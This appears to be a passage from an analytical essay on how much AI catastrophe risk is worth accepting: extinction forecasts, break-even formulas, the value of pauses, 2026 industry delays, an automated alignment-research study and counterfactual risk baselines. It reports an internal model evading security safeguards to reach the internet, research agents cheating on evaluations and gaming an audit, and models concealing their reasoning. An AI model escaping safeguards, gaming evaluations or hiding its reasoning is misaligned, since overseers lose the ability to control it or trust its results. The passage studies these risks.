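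The most systematic attempt to do better is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were experts on the various risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people worked through four stages, with incentives to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the results to estimate how dangerous the coming decades are. The experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the experts gave 20% and the superforecasters gave 9%.

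| Estimate | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe from all causes | 1 in 6 | 100 years | 0.18% |
| Ord, AI only | 1 in 10 | 100 years | 0.11% |
| Ord, everything except AI (implied) | 7.4% | 100 years | 0.08% |
| Tournament experts, extinction from all causes | 6% | 78 years | 0.08% |
| Superforecasters, extinction from all causes | 1% | 78 years | 0.013% |

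The tournament totals include AI, so both groups must think the non-AI risk of extinction is lower than the figures in the table. Their figures differ from Ord's partly because he also counts catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. In the model where people can launch later and safety research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, the experts' total would justify an AI risk of at most 0.8%, but the superforecasters' total would justify at most 0.13%.

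Months of argument didn't bring the groups together as the organisers had hoped, according to *The extinction tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Later events haven't shown which group is right either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, though both underestimated AI progress. The two groups had given similar forecasts on many short-range questions, so the answers could provide little evidence for one group's view of extinction over the other's.

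A non-AI risk of 0.01% to 0.1% a year seems a reasonable working range, though the true figure could be lower, and it could rise. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that software well below superintelligence will help people engineer organisms, until one capable and fanatical person could kill everyone. On this view, biotechnology is so dangerous that superintelligence would add little extra risk. That may be too pessimistic about biological defences, but it shows that AI risk is hard to separate from other risks. A pandemic designed with an AI model's help is both an AI risk and a biological one, and a developer who counts it only as background risk will overstate the case for launching.

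### The time of perils

The *time of perils* hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a lasting low level if humanity survives the present period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined intelligent creatures on many planets discovering science and soon gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some of them limit how that power may be used and survive, and the others perish.

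The philosopher Derek Parfit had already explained in 1984 why so much might depend on surviving the period of danger. He argued that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent everything later generations would have done. Ord combines this argument with the idea that the danger is temporary. He thinks humanity has become powerful faster than it has become wise, and that it could grow out of the danger by developing virtues such as patience and unity.

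David Thorstad doubts that it will. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value $v$ and the same risk of extinction $r$. The expected value of the future is then

$$\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that somebody can cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century goes up by $fr$. Survival is worth $v/r$, since it secures the present century as well as the future after it. The value of the action is therefore

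$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv$$

The risk $r$ cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, the same as halving a 2% risk. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk, but the future this saves is shorter by the same proportion.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad supposes that the risk stays at $r$ per century for $N$ centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level. The next table gives his values, in centuries of human life, for an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk when $r$ is 20%.

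| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Without a safe period, the same action would be worth 0.1. So preventing a catastrophe now is enormously valuable only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger for only a weekend and has good reason to try very hard to survive. The other is in danger for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do this weekend, so they might as well enjoy the weekend.

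He thinks the hypothesis lacks good support. The main reason to believe that risk is high today is new technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning could suggest that risk will rise. He examines three reasons to expect risk to fall (growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space) and finds them all weak. In a footnote, he sets aside a fourth, that AI might end the danger, because the question is too large for the paper. His criticism therefore doesn't refute the case for accepting some AI risk to reduce other risks. It may strengthen that case, because AI could reduce risk by more if nothing else is going to end the danger.

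### How much risk a safer world would justify

Thorstad's model also gives a limit on AI risk. At a constant risk of $r_0$ per century, humanity can expect to last $1/r_0$ centuries, counting the one in which it dies out. Suppose an AI launch has a one-off probability $q$ of causing extinction, and that if it succeeds the risk becomes $r_1$. Launching then gives an expected $(1-q)/r_1$ centuries. This equals $1/r_0$, the result of never building the AI, when

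$$q^*=1-\frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

If a successful AI would cut the risk from 10% per century to 1%, a launch risk of up to 90% is better than never launching. If it would cut the risk only to 5%, the limit is 50%. If it would leave the risk at 10%, no launch risk is acceptable. (Thorstad counts only the centuries that humanity gets through completely, which would raise the first two limits to about 91% and 53%.)

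These limits assume that the danger would last forever without AI. Suppose instead that it would fall to the same level $r_1$ by itself after $N$ centuries. The break-even risk is then

$$q^*=\left[1-(1-r_0)^N\right]\left(1-\frac{r_1}{r_0}\right)$$

where the square bracket is the chance that humanity dies out before the danger ends. The table again starts from a risk of 10% per century.

| Risk per century after a successful launch | Danger never ends without AI | Ends by itself after 5 centuries | Ends by itself after 1 century |
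|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 9% |
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Believing in the time of perils can therefore be a reason to accept less risk from AI. Someone who expects wiser governments and better vaccines to end the danger within a century should accept a tenth as much AI risk as someone who thinks only AI can end it. Justifying a very large risk from launching AI requires believing that AI would end the danger and that nothing else would.

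The highest risk of AI catastrophe worth accepting also depends on the present level of risk. Suppose AI would leave a risk of 1% per century. If the present risk is 7.4% per century, as Ord's estimates imply, the limit is 86%. The superforecasters' total is equivalent to about 1.3% per century, which gives a limit of at most 22%. All of these limits assume that the alternative is never building the AI. If a safer version could be built later, the limit falls to about 1% or less in the examples above.

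### How AI might make the world safer

Defence against pandemics is probably the most promising way for AI to reduce other risks. Better technology could help people detect new diseases early, develop vaccines and organise quarantines. But if AI removed all of the risk that Ord attributes to engineered pandemics and no other risk, the non-AI risk would fall only from 7.4% per century to about 4.2%. The highest tolerable AI risk, compared with never building AI, would then be 43%, and humanity could still expect to last only about 2,400 years.

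AI might also help countries cooperate, for example by checking whether each side is keeping to a treaty. If a country with 5% of the world's population went as far as joining a united world government, it would care about the safety of twenty times as many people, but Thorstad considers this increase far too small to end the time of perils. His standard is demanding, though, because he is asking whether reducing risk has astronomical value. Under the break-even formula, cooperation that only halved the risk would justify a launch risk of up to 50%.

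A more drastic possibility is that one government or AI system becomes powerful enough to prevent anyone else from starting a war or building a weapon. This would probably reduce extinction risk more than anything else on the list, but it could itself be an existential catastrophe. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post on the economics of AI risk, mentions Ord's "world in chains", in which a global regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible forever. If the case for launching an AI relies on a dominant power to bring safety, the launch risk should include the chance of lasting tyranny. If a launch has a 5% chance of killing everyone and, when it doesn't, a 30% chance of producing such a regime, the total risk of existential catastrophe is 33.5%.

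Settling other planets would protect humanity least from the largest risks. It would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only about 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. Thorstad points out that a colony on Mars would hardly stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. People could also carry an engineered disease there. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning because nothing travels faster than light, but such colonies are many thousands of years in the future. Some writers also think that space settlement would increase the risk of war.

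### How AI might keep the world dangerous

Technologies that protect people can often harm them too. Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids because he thinks someone is more likely to use the methods to steer an asteroid towards the Earth than we are to need them to steer one away. Similarly, an AI system that helps design medicines by predicting how to block a virus may also help someone make one more dangerous.

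A successful launch might also be followed by many others. Suppose AI cuts the risk from war and disease from 10% per century to 1%, but several companies and governments keep releasing new systems, which together create a 0.1% yearly risk of their own. The total over a century is

$$1-(0.99\times0.999^{100})\approx10.4\%$$

which is slightly worse than before. The first launch would not have been worth any risk at all. A single dominant AI would avoid this problem, at the price of making a permanent tyranny more likely.

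The danger could also build up slowly. Growiec and Prettner describe a future in which people gradually lose power to AI systems until they can no longer recover it, without any single disaster. A developer might count the launch of such systems as a success for decades. Any estimate of the later risk $r_1$ has to include this gradual loss of power, along with the danger from every AI system that follows. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Muñoz Morán, extends Thorstad's model to more complicated paths of risk over time, including ones with more than one dangerous period.

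### Whether richer societies buy more safety

If AI made the world much richer, people might spend some of the money on protecting themselves. This is the best-developed economic argument for a time of perils. Aschenbrenner first set it out in a 2020 draft paper, and *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents a revised version.

They begin without any policy at all. The yearly hazard $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology, and the chance that humanity avoids a human-made catastrophe forever is

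$$S_\infty=e^{-\int_0^\infty\delta_t\,dt}$$

Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is above zero only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for the total hazard over all time to stay finite. If technology stops at a level where the hazard is positive, catastrophe is certain in the end, however small the hazard. Faster progress means less time at each dangerous level of technology, so it either improves humanity's chances or, if the hazard never falls far enough, makes no difference.

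The fuller model explains why the hazard might fall. Society could consume everything its technology $A$ allows, but it chooses a fraction $x$ and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^\alpha x^\beta$$

so more advanced technology is more dangerous and sacrifices reduce the danger. While people are poor, they value extra consumption too much to give any of it up, and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they pay for more and more safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve and have also proposed for pollution.

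Humanity has a chance of lasting survival in this model only if two conditions hold. The first is $\beta>\alpha$, which means that a society with better technology can reduce its risk without consuming less. If it can't, the only way to survive is to let consumption fall towards zero. The second is that extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer. This requires $\gamma$, which works like $\theta$ in Growiec and Prettner's model, to be above 1. Many economists think $\gamma$ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5.

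In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of lasting survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some parameters to produce the present hazard and the date of the peak, so these figures are illustrations. The 0.1% comes from the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Aird leaves that number out of his database because it wasn't intended as an estimate.

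The simulation gives another reason to doubt the highest limits on how much AI risk to tolerate. If humanity has a 65% chance of surviving the period of danger without AI, then even an AI that would immediately end all human-made danger is worth launching only if the risk of catastrophe from the launch is at most 35%. If the danger were permanent, the limit would be close to 100%.

The model also supports a fast AI launch less than it first appears to, because its clearest results concern state risk, whereas launching a superintelligence is mainly a transition risk. For transition risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can raise total risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. If each new technology carries a separate, fixed risk of catastrophe, faster progress only brings those risks forward, and the safest course is never to develop the technologies. Refusing to build one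 technology is also different from stagnation, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept measures against particular dangers that slow general progress only slightly. In the newest version (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero, which is compatible with a ban on superintelligence alone.

The results also depend on balanced progress and good policy. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of lasting survival falls to zero. AI could have that effect if it designed weapons faster than governments learned to control them. Thorstad adds that safety is a global public good. Every country benefits when another pays for it, so each has a reason to spend too little. He also objected that the 2020 version treated consumption as the source of danger, when most people who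 worry about extinction worry about technology. The newer model largely answers this objection by making technology the source.

Other critics focus on the equation for the hazard. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of the 2020 version, calls that version's equation a vast simplification and finds the conclusions not very robust. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, suggests that the argument for speed may fail if AI makes the peak of the curve high enough. It also points out that people could try to lower the peak by spending more on safety without slowing growth. This point seems right, and it applies to much of what governments could do about AI.

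If AI supplies the wealth, it will help only if people can still spend it on safety once they are rich. Growiec and Prettner warn that if AI systems' values become fixed before anyone recognises that growth is increasing the risk, the systems may underestimate the danger and not act on it. The extra wealth would then not lead to more caution.

### What evidence would settle it

Waiting to see whether the world becomes safer would take far too long. A risk of 1% per century is about 1 in 10,000 per year. By the method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for natural extinction, humanity would have to survive for about 23,000 years after the launch before survival alone showed that a higher risk was unlikely. That is how long it would take, at 1 in 10,000 per year, for the chance of having survived to fall to 10%, the threshold they used. Useful evidence therefore has to come from how the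 dangers and the defences work.

Researchers could gather some of that evidence now. They could measure whether AI helps defenders more than attackers by giving the same model to one team that screens DNA orders and another that tries to get harmless test sequences past the screen. Economists could track whether governments spend a growing share of national income on safety as AI makes them richer. Ord estimated that the world spent only about \$100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out most of the relevant effort, such as regulation. Forecasters could find questions about the next few years that people with high and low estimates of extinction risk would answer differently.

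It is harder to test in advance whether one AI system will dominate or many will compete, or how a system more capable than its testers will behave. Good results from weaker systems would also be ambiguous. If narrow AI tools prove very effective against pandemics, that supports the claim that AI can lower existential risk, but it also leaves less danger that only superintelligence could remove.

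## How much safety a delay buys

The break-even formula uses two numbers. One is the background hazard, which is the danger from war and engineered disease. The other is $k$, the yearly rate at which AI risk falls while people wait. An error in $k$ matters just as much as an error in the background hazard. The table keeps the background hazard at 0.1% a year and starts from an AI risk of 10%.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Break-even AI risk | Best wait | Total risk, including the wait |
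|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 9% | 10 years | just under 10% |
| 10% | about 1% | 23 years | 3.3% |
| 50% | about 0.2% | 8 years | 1.0% |

The model applies these rates continuously, so a rate of 50% cuts the risk by about 39% in a year. Someone who thinks safety research is nearly useless can accept about 45 times as much risk at launch as someone who is optimistic about it.

A much lower $k$ is enough to justify waiting at all. At an AI risk of 10%, another year's delay lowers the total risk of extinction as long as $k$ is above about 0.9%. For someone who counts the deaths of people alive today, $k$ would have to be about 22%, using Bostrom's lifespans. If $k$ is actually 10%, someone trying to minimize the risk of extinction should wait, but someone counting the deaths of people alive today should launch.

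Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. How much a delay reduces that risk depends on how they use the time. If a company postpones a launch for a year and spends the year making the system more capable, it may launch something more dangerous than it had at the start.

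### What people could do with the time

In September, Amodei asked for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong by spending that time on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he has in mind: better day-to-day operations, alignment with human values, longer testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

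If two years would halve the risk, which is a modest reading of "greatly", then $k$ is about 35% and the break-even risk is only 0.3%. Starting from a 10% risk, people should wait about ten years instead of two. Amodei could reply that research will slow once people have solved the easier problems, as Bostrom expects. If research stopped after two years, launching at a 5% risk would be right under the model. But he would need evidence that research will slow so sharply.

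Some of the research may take longer. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog wanted to understand alignment well enough to know that a training process that seemed to work had really worked. They thought solving this definitively "could easily take many years".

Governments also need time to respond to AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blogger fears that rapid change will strain an already fragile society. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states on 23 November to develop a common framework for AI risk within a year, according to Business Standard. A six-week delay would make almost no difference, but a year or two might let governments agree on such rules before the most dangerous systems exist,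 though they could also fail to agree in that time.

### Why waiting might achieve little

Safety researchers may learn little from systems that are too weak. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense for this reason. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and thinks present models are far more informative.

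The same objection might apply to a pause now. If a superintelligence differs from today's models as much as today's models differ from those of 2023, much of what researchers learned during a two-year pause might not apply to it. That is a good argument for pausing late, as Bostrom recommends, if developers can still stop by then.

Computing power would also accumulate during a pause in training, unless governments stopped chip production as well. If the largest possible training run grows fourfold every year, then after a two-year pause developers could train a model with sixteen times as much computing power as the last one. They would have reached that scale by then even without a pause, but the pause would remove the models in between, which might have revealed problems while the problems were still small. Governments could avoid the jump by limiting how fast training runs grow instead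 of halting them. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

### A delay by one developer and a delay by all

A company that waits alone also has to consider who will overtake it. The next table shows how much of the AI risk a delay removes at each rate of safety progress.

| Length of delay | At 1% a year | At 10% a year | At 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
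| Three months | 0.25% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Two years | 2% | 18% | 63% |

Suppose the first superintelligence determines what happens to everyone, and safety improves at 50% a year. The leading company is three months ahead, and its system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If every developer waits two years, the leader can launch with a 3.7% risk. If only the leader waits, a rival will launch after about three months. If the rival is careless and its system carries a 15% risk, the leader's caution raises the risk from 10% to 15%.

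A company acting alone can still reduce the risk by waiting for less time than its lead. In the example, a wait of just under three months would cut the risk to about 8.8%. The company could wait longer if its rivals used safety research it had published, or if they followed its example and waited too.

This distinction makes it hard to tell what opponents of a pause object to. Amodei, for example, gives three reasons for rejecting one: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on who else stops. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a pause is mostly about diplomacy; otherwise, it is about how much the extra time would improve safety and what people would lose by waiting.

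So far, coordination hasn't gone beyond talks and expressions of support. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has talked with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal but that the American and Chinese governments rejected it. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

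### The pauses and delays of 2026

Two companies slowed down anyway. One was OpenAI, which in September paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard reports that OpenAI used the pause to focus on safety and security, and that the company said pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage. This is good evidence that a company will stop after a serious incident, but much weaker evidence that the pause lowered the risk of catastrophe, because nobody knows how much of that risk came from the weaknesses OpenAI fixed.

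Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and started improving its training data and environments to support alignment.

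The number of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain, or how many an attacker could have used. Better security makes a model harder to steal without making it better aligned. If research reduces AI risk by 10% a year, six weeks of it would remove only about 1% of the risk. Transferring staff may matter more than the delay, because it could speed up safety progress for as long as those people stay in their new jobs.

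Anthropic also announced an experimental 14-day wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the new model for research on making future models more capable. It can still use older models for that research, and the new one for safety work. Safety researchers would get a short head start with the best available model, but capabilities research would hardly slow down.

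Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and he wants the car to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, AI will take six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks. But Amodei calls the rule "a first small step", so it may be a poor guide to how long Anthropic would eventually be willing to wait.

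### What automated researchers achieved

A delay would improve safety more if AI systems could do much of the safety research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley. The test covered ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

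For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper. After a monitoring model checked the code, the agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The agent then tried again, with access to what the other agents had found. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or training on test questions. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

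The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

A model that went from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing the fault on only one test.

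For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each worked for up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each automated result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

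In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on that audit, so the 65% may overstate how well aligned the model became.

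The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. The researchers excluded the cases they caught but warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the evaluation.

If results like these carried over to dangerous systems, $k$ could be much higher than 10%. But the agents need a test to work towards, and nobody has a test for a fault that hasn't appeared yet. Other faults may appear only when a system works for days at a time, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

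Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 10%, with two percentage points coming from faults that researchers can already test for and eight from faults they can't. Even if AI agents removed all the testable faults within a week, the risk would still be 8%, and reducing it further would depend on slower research.

### Measuring the rate

The evidence from the pauses and the study doesn't measure how fast the risk of catastrophe falls. Experts also disagree about the size of the risk. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous". However, $k$ is a proportional rate, so researchers could estimate it without knowing the size of the risk if they could count something that falls in proportion to the risk.

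One possible measure of safety progress is the share of serious faults that a developer's safety methods miss. An independent team could plant hidden faults in a model, such as a tendency to sabotage code in rare circumstances, and ask the developer to find and remove them. A year later, the team could plant new faults of similar difficulty in the same original model. If the developer missed 40 out of 100 faults the first time and 30 out of 100 the second, the miss rate would have fallen by a quarter. Repeating the test on newer models would show whether safety methods were keeping up with capability.

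Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI system to predict which new faults will appear in the next generation of models, using only what people know about earlier generations. Human researchers could try to make the same predictions. If their predictions improved substantially after an extra year of studying present models, that would be evidence against the objection that these models are too weak to teach researchers much.

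Both tests could mislead. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. A model that became better at hiding its faults could look safer every year. Results may also depend on who does the testing. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies are promising to set their own auditing parameters and choose their own evaluators.

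Even a rough estimate would help if the counted faults tracked catastrophic risk closely enough. For a system with a 10% risk, people deciding whether to wait mainly need to know whether the rate is below 1%, above 22% or in between.

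## Which counterfactual baseline to subtract

Researchers could measure a system's danger perfectly and still disagree about its marginal risk, because they also have to subtract the risk under a baseline. Nobody can observe the baseline, since it is a world that won't exist if the developer goes ahead. The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether the system is acceptable.

### One system, five baselines

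Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that could help people make biological weapons. Attackers use whichever tool helps them most, and the chance of a catastrophic attack within five years of the release is 5%. The table compares this risk with five baselines, using invented numbers.

| Baseline | Best tool attackers would have | Chance of catastrophe under the baseline | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
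| No modern AI | Technology from 2023 | 1% | 4 points |
| Today's most dangerous available model | A competitor's badly guarded chatbot | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
| The developer's previous model | That model alone | 3% | 2 points |
| A rival's next model | An equally helpful model due next month | 5% | 0 points |
| Coordination | Models that all developers have agreed to guard | 1.5% | 3.5 points |

If a regulator allows one percentage point of added risk, the chatbot passes under two baselines and fails under three, even though the risk people face is 5% in every row.

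The comparison with 2023 shows how much AI has raised the danger, but it can attribute the same increase to several companies. If five companies released equally helpful chatbots, each would have a marginal risk of four points, even though all five together would add only four.

Using today's most dangerous model as the baseline avoids this double counting and gives the best forecast of what the release will change if everyone else carries on as before. But the result depends on the least careful developer in the market. If the competitor fixed its safeguards, the most dangerous remaining model would be the company's own previous one, and the marginal risk of the same chatbot would rise from half a point to two points.

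A company can easily test its previous model, but comparing a new model only with that one ignores what attackers can get elsewhere.

If companies include the systems they expect from competitors in the baseline, their forecasts can be self-fulfilling. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company may then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Imagine two companies whose models carry a total risk of 1% if both keep their safeguards and 5% if either drops them. If each expects the other to drop its safeguards, each calculates that dropping its own adds no risk, so both drop them. If each expects the other to keep them, each calculates that dropping its own would add four percentage points, so both keep them. Either forecast would turn out to be correct, so the companies can't choose between the baselines by forecasting accurately.

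Coordination is the hardest baseline to estimate because it depends on what companies and governments could agree to do. Someone who thinks an agreement is impossible will expect the rival's model to appear anyway and get the same answer, zero, as in the row above. But a government that could impose an agreement should use this baseline, since the agreement is one of its options.

### How companies state their baselines

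Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed AI companies' safety policies and found that these do not consistently specify which type the companies use.

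Several companies have used pre-AI baselines for biological weapons. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI compared the help a novice would get from a model with the help they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 in its October 2024 policy, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

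Other comparisons are closer to a post-AI baseline, such as the comparisons with rivals' models that OpenAI, Microsoft and others allow. As an example of using a developer's previous model as the baseline, Williams and colleagues cite the British AI Safety Institute's test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version. Their list of possible baselines doesn't include a world in which developers coordinate.

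One company can use two baselines for the same model. OpenAI's 2025 framework compared a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether it was dangerous, but allowed a comparison with rivals when deciding whether to weaken its safeguards. A model could therefore count as highly dangerous under the first comparison and as adding almost no risk under the second.

Even "2023 technology" is ambiguous, since it could mean the whole world of 2023 or today's world without modern AI. If cheaper laboratory equipment alone has raised the risk of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 2% since then, the hypothetical chatbot's marginal risk is four percentage points against the first baseline but three against the second. The Frontier Model Forum sees a reason to fix the year, since improvements in other tools can otherwise hide a dangerous increase in what AI can do, but it thinks a fixed year may become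 too inflexible in the long run.

Alaga and Chen want companies to say which type of baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The last step matters because companies that judge each new model against a post-AI baseline can approve every one while total risk keeps growing.

### Three developers and one catastrophe

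The choice of baseline matters most when several developers could each cause the same catastrophe. Consider three developers who are trying to build a system powerful enough to decide humanity's future. Each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding. Whichever succeeds first has a 90% chance of having built a misaligned system that kills everyone, and otherwise its system prevents the others from doing any harm. With $n$ developers, the risk is

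$$0.9\,(1-0.2^n)$$

This is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three. The third adds just 2.88 percentage points because it matters only when the other two both fail, which happens 4% of the time.

Each of the three developers adds 2.88 percentage points to the risk from the other two. These contributions total 8.64 points, so more than 80 points of the total risk are not attributed to any developer. Yet if all three stopped, the whole 89.28% risk would disappear. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, meaning that there are more causes than the outcome needs, so removing any one of them changes little. If each developer were certain to succeed, each would add nothing to the risk from the other two, and the total risk would be 90%.

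A comparison with a world in which nobody else is building such a system has the opposite fault, because it assigns 72 points to each of the three developers, or 216 points in total.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, divides the total among the developers without gaps or double counting. Each developer's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the developers could join. Here a developer adds 72 points if it joins first, 14.4 if second and 2.88 if third, so its share is 29.76 points, a third of the total.

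The next table changes each developer's chance of success and keeps the 90% chance of misalignment.

| Each developer's chance of success | Total risk with three developers | Added by the last to join | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.8% | 4.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 30% | 59.1% | 13.2 points | 19.7 points |
| 80% | 89.3% | 2.9 points | 29.8 points |

When success is unlikely, the two ways of counting give nearly the same result. As success becomes more likely, the total keeps rising, but the last developer's contribution rises and then falls. A limit of five points of marginal risk would therefore stop these developers in the middle row but let them go ahead in the bottom row, even though they are far more dangerous there.

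Equal shares are right only because the three developers are identical. Suppose the third one's system is only 10% likely to be misaligned, and all developers who succeed are equally likely to be first. Its entry lowers the total risk from 86.4% to about 63%, because it sometimes beats a careless developer. Its Shapley value is about minus 13 percentage points, and each careless developer's is 38. So a careful company can get credit under this method for getting ahead of a careless one, but the credit depends on the company being right about its own safety.

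Shapley values also depend on who counts as a participant. If all three original developers need chips from a single supplier and the regulator includes that supplier, the supplier's share is about 62 points and each developer's falls to 9. No calculation can show whether this is a fair way to divide the responsibility.

Each of these numbers is useful for a different decision. A developer considering quitting alone should expect to reduce the risk by 2.88 points if nobody reacts. A government that can stop all three developers should expect to reduce it by 89.28 points. The Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of either decision, but a regulator could use it to divide a fixed total of permitted risk among companies, much as European railway engineers divide a tolerable risk among technical systems. A company would be mistaken to cite its 2.88 points as a reason to oppose a rule that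 would stop everyone.

### Harm that somebody else would have caused

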